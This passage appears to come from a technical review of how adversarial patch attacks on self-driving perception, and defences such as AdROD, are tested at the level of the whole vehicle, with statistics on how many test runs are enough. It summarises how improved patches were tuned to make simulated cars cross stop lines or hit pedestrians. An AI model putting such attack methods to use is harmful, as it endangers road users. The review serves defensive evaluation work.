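AdROD still more than halved the patches' success rate, but they got past its continuous mode about nine to twelve times as often as in the first trial. A buyer who had seen only the 2.5% figure would have expected much better protection.

The challenge figures are also less precise than they look. All three percentages in the first row match whole numbers of frames out of 32, and those in the second row match whole numbers out of 29. Each row may therefore come from a single approach, since 30 frames at that speed cover about 17 m. If so, the 31.0% is 9 frames out of 29, which is compatible with a true rate between 15% and 51%. The real uncertainty is even greater because neighbouring frames look alike.

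Neither trial shows whether a car would have stopped. In later simulations, the researchers used a car that starts to brake once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. In the first outdoor trial, the undefended detector still detected the sign between 20 and 12 m, so a car following that rule would probably have started to brake before the patch had any effect.

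### Patches that fool the detector but not the car

None of the older stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tested made their simulated car cross the stop line, partly because of how they built the simulation. They first measured each detection rate outdoors from at least 400 frames. In the simulator, they then randomly deleted detections of an ordinary stop sign to match the measured rate for each of nine stretches of road.

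Random deletion rarely produces long gaps, even for an attack that hid the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. On a real road, low sun might make the patch work throughout that stretch on one approach, and the patch might then fail completely on the next. The tracker could therefore lose the sign in up to 9.6% of approaches with the same success rate per frame, so the older attacks may be somewhat more dangerous than their score of zero suggests.

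The researchers improved the attacks in two ways. Earlier patches were optimised for all sign sizes equally, but a car travelling at a steady speed records many more images of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one:

number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide ∝ 1 / s²

A width of 50 pixels is therefore four times as common as a width of 100. The first change was to optimise the patches for this mix of sizes. The second was to leave out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. On average, the first change alone raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line by 20 percentage points, the second alone by 28, and both together by about 70.

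| Improved attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 10 of 10 runs | Left out | Left out |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Left out |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues left out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign. At higher speeds the car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the patches work best.

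The older attacks were much more dangerous when the hidden object was a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an adversarial T-shirt from earlier research on real footage. In 90 simulated runs with three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian 47% of the time with the original pattern and 82% with an improved one. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a tracker that copes with attacked stop signs will also protect pedestrians.

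The zero for the older stop-sign attacks can also mislead someone testing a defence. If a supplier tried its defence against those patches in the same simulator, the car would stop every time, just as it would without the defence.

### Attacks on complete driving programs

Some driving programs have built-in rules that can stop an attack even though nobody designed them for security. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition held in a driving simulator. They left the programs' code and settings unchanged. All three use cameras without lidar. The attacker knew the parameters of the image model but not the program's other rules.

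The first attack used a patch of several square metres on a straight road to make the car stop for no reason. It worked on all three programs, and three repeats on TCP gave the same result. Neither a patch of random noise nor one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting stopped TCP's car. A test that counts only missed stop signs would not detect this attack, because it causes needless braking.

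The second attack was meant to steer the car into the opposite lane or make it miss a right-hand bend. On TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the model's planned direction, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point.

When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the same patches made the car leave its lane. NEAT's car stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues found that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

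A simple rule like this takes almost no computing time and works whatever the patch looks like. However, an attacker who knew the rule could try to push the path only as far as it allows, or interfere with the GPS signal as well, and the study excluded both options.

The study covers two places in one simulated town, with few repeats. The researchers also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, because bright daylight bleached their colours. Real sunlight might weaken the stopping attack too, so its success on all three programs does not show that it would work on a road.

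### AdROD's stopping tests

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD in closed-loop simulation with OpenCDA, a driving system linked to the CARLA simulator. The car approached a stop sign at a steady speed between 20 and 40 km/h (12 to 25 mph), and the detector processed 20 images a second. The researchers sorted the results into safe stops, where the car halted before the line; marginal stops, where it halted on the line or slightly beyond it; and missed stops, where it never braked for the sign.

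Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD. With a SysAdv patch on the sign, the undefended car did much worse as speed increased. With AdROD, the car missed no stops in either mode up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none in continuous mode but occasionally missed one in on-demand mode.

The on-demand mode waits three frames before starting its extra detectors. At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.7 m during that wait if the camera takes 20 frames a second, and 6.7 m if it takes 5. The on-demand mode missed more stops when the researchers lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 frames a second.

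The continuous mode had no missed stops even at these low rates, which is encouraging because it processes only 5.4 images a second on the Jetson embedded computer. But the researchers describe changing only how often results arrived. On a real computer, each result would also be about 0.19 seconds old, and a car at 40 km/h travels 2 m in that time.

The braking rule helps to explain how a car can stop even when an attack succeeds in many frames. For one of the patches in the vehicle challenge, the attack success rate was 75.9% without AdROD and 31.0% with it. Suppose the car must detect the sign at least three times in ten frames to stop. If the frames are independent, it would make too few detections in 55% of approaches at the higher rate and in only 0.2% at the lower rate, so AdROD might have prevented nearly all missed stops for that patch. Like the simulation by Wang and colleagues,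 this calculation is too optimistic if misses come in long runs.

Some of the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the patch's brightness to its surroundings, on a scale from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (a full match). At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops at a setting of 0.6. At 1 the rate was much lower, though still above 10%. AdROD had no missed stops at any setting above the standard 0.5, so the size of its improvement over the undefended car depends on the setting used for the comparison.

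Another limitation is that AdROD's tests end at 25 mph, where those of Wang and colleagues begin. The improved attacks became much more dangerous at 30 and 35 mph. The researchers also report no stopping tests with the adaptive patches they designed to beat AdROD. Their results are good evidence of protection at low speed against one type of patch, but they don't show that the car would stop from 30 mph.

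### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

Most researchers do not test the effect on the whole vehicle. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, which covers work up to 2021, about three quarters of the entries contained no vehicle-level test. By comparison, every paper on attacks against drones tested the effect on the whole system, as did 94% of papers on speech recognition. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the cost of cars and the work needed to adapt a simulator. Among the vehicle-level tests they compare, eight papers used simulation and only three used a real vehicle.

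They also ran their own test to show what component-level results can miss. They tried three published stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. At 10 mph, two of the attacks hid the sign for 50 frames in a row, yet neither made the car cross the line in any combination. The third succeeded only at 10 mph.

By contrast, the improved attacks by Wang and colleagues worked best at high speed. The two results are compatible. A slow car brakes late, so a patch that works at close range can still affect it, while a fast car must react to a sign when it is still far away. Testing at a single speed could therefore miss one of these dangers.

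More vehicle-level studies have appeared since. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for attacks tested by their effect on the vehicle's behaviour. They narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidates and then to 21 relevant papers. Their selection rules differ from those of Shen and colleagues, so the numbers cannot be used to tell whether the share of vehicle-level tests has risen, but they suggest that the field was still small.

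Tests have become easier to repeat. Wong and colleagues used driving programs that anyone can download and proposed a public ranking of attacks and defences in the same simulator.

### What to measure

A useful test report covers the harm the defence prevents and the harm it causes.

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Runs in which the car fails to stop, out of all runs | Reporting missed frames instead |
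| Collisions | Runs in which the car hits something, with the speed at impact | Testing only on empty roads |
| Stopping margin | Distance between the car and the line, negative if the car is past it | Giving only the average |
| Needless braking | Braking without a real reason, per hour of ordinary driving | Testing only with attacks |
| Delay | Time from recording an image to the braking command | Leaving out the slowest cases |
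| Clean accuracy | Performance on unattacked images, overall and for stop signs | Averaging over all kinds of object |

Averages can hide dangerous cases. If a car stops 1 m before the line in nine runs and 4 m past it in the tenth, it still stops half a metre before the line on average. Similarly, AdROD's on-demand mode processes an image every 72 milliseconds on average during an attack, which is within the 100-millisecond limit that the researchers cite. But when it has to run all ten extra detectors, their figures imply a delay of almost 200 milliseconds.

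Testers need to record each measure under four conditions: no attack or defence, the defence alone, the attack alone, and both together. The first shows how well the car normally drives. The second reveals any needless braking or loss of accuracy that the defence causes. The third shows whether the attack is strong enough to be worth testing. Without this result, a defence can get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

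Tests of end-to-end models need a few more measurements, since an attack can affect the whole route. Zeng and colleagues record how much of the route the car completes and how often it leaves the road, departs from the route, stands still for too long or runs out of time. These measurements distinguish an attack that makes the car stop from one that steers it off the road.

### How many runs are enough

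A test without a single missed stop does not prove that the car always stops. If the true rate of missed stops is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A car that misses 7.2% of stops, or about one in 14, would still get through 40 runs without a miss about 5% of the time.

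| Runs, none with a missed stop | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. One missed stop in 40 runs raises the limit from 7.2% to about 11%.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of attacks. Wang and colleagues ran each older attack ten times at each speed, so if an attack never succeeded at a given speed, that result alone still allows a true success rate of up to 26%. The stopping attack on TCP succeeded in all three runs, which shows only that it works at least 37% of the time.

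The tester measures needless braking per hour instead of per run, so 300 hours without an event are still consistent with a true rate of one every 100 hours.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions resemble those in which the car will drive. Frames from one approach are not independent, so 1,000 frames from three approaches are closer to three observations than to 1,000. Forty runs at noon provide little information about performance at dusk. In a simulator, the tester has to vary the starting position, light and weather, or the program may repeat almost the same run 40 times.

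The 7.2% limit applies only to the patch tested, however many runs are made, and another patch could succeed every time. The tester should therefore find the strongest adaptive attack first and then use the runs to test it.

On a track, 300 runs at four minutes each take 20 hours for a single combination of patch, speed and light. A carmaker can do most of these runs in simulation, then repeat a few dozen on the track at the speeds where the simulated car came closest to failing. If the track results are clearly worse than the simulated ones, the simulator needs correcting before anyone relies on the simulated results.

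### A protection statement for AdROD

A protection statement puts the claim, the evidence and the gaps in one place, so a buyer can compare it with another supplier's. The example below is for AdROD's continuous mode. The results come from Wu and colleagues, but the 40 simulated runs per speed and the frame counts for the vehicle challenge are assumed for this example. All ranges are at 95% confidence.

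| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 20 to 40 km/h, the car does not miss a stop because of a printed SysAdv patch on the stop sign |
| Defended system | Small YOLO detector with ten generated detectors per frame; the car brakes after three detections |
| Threat model | The attacker can put a patch on the sign and knows everything except the random numbers, but cannot alter the camera, the computer or the image data |
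| Test on altered images | Strongest adaptive patch, 256 images: success in 25.7% of frames (range 21% to 31%), compared with 62.1% for the same patch on the undefended detector |
| First outdoor trial | Success in 2.5% of frames on average; no range, because the frames are not independent |
| Vehicle challenge | Success in 21.9% of frames (9% to 40%) and 31.0% (15% to 51%), compared with 71.9% and 75.9% undefended; the true ranges are wider, because the frames are not independent |
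| Closed-loop simulation | No missed stop at any speed; with 40 runs, up to 7.2% at each speed |
| Whole vehicle on a track | Not tested |
| Cost | Clean mAP falls from 0.562 to 0.541; 5.4 images a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier; needless braking not measured |
| Not covered | Speeds above 40 km/h, adaptive patches in closed-loop tests, false stop signs, attacks on the camera itself, poisoned models, driving models that do not draw boxes |
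| New test required after | A new or retrained model, a different camera or resolution, a slower computer, a change to the tracker or braking rule, a higher permitted speed, or a published attack that works better |

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but the simulation tested the car only against the standard patch, so the statement supports a narrower claim than the threat model might suggest. To claim protection against informed attackers, a carmaker has to repeat the stopping tests with the best adaptive patch.

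After some changes, the maker needs to repeat only some of the tests. If the brakes change, the per-frame success rates remain valid, and only the closed-loop and track tests need repeating. A new camera affects every test because it changes the patch's size and sharpness in the detector's input. A retrained model also needs a new adaptive attack, since the old patches were designed for different parameters.
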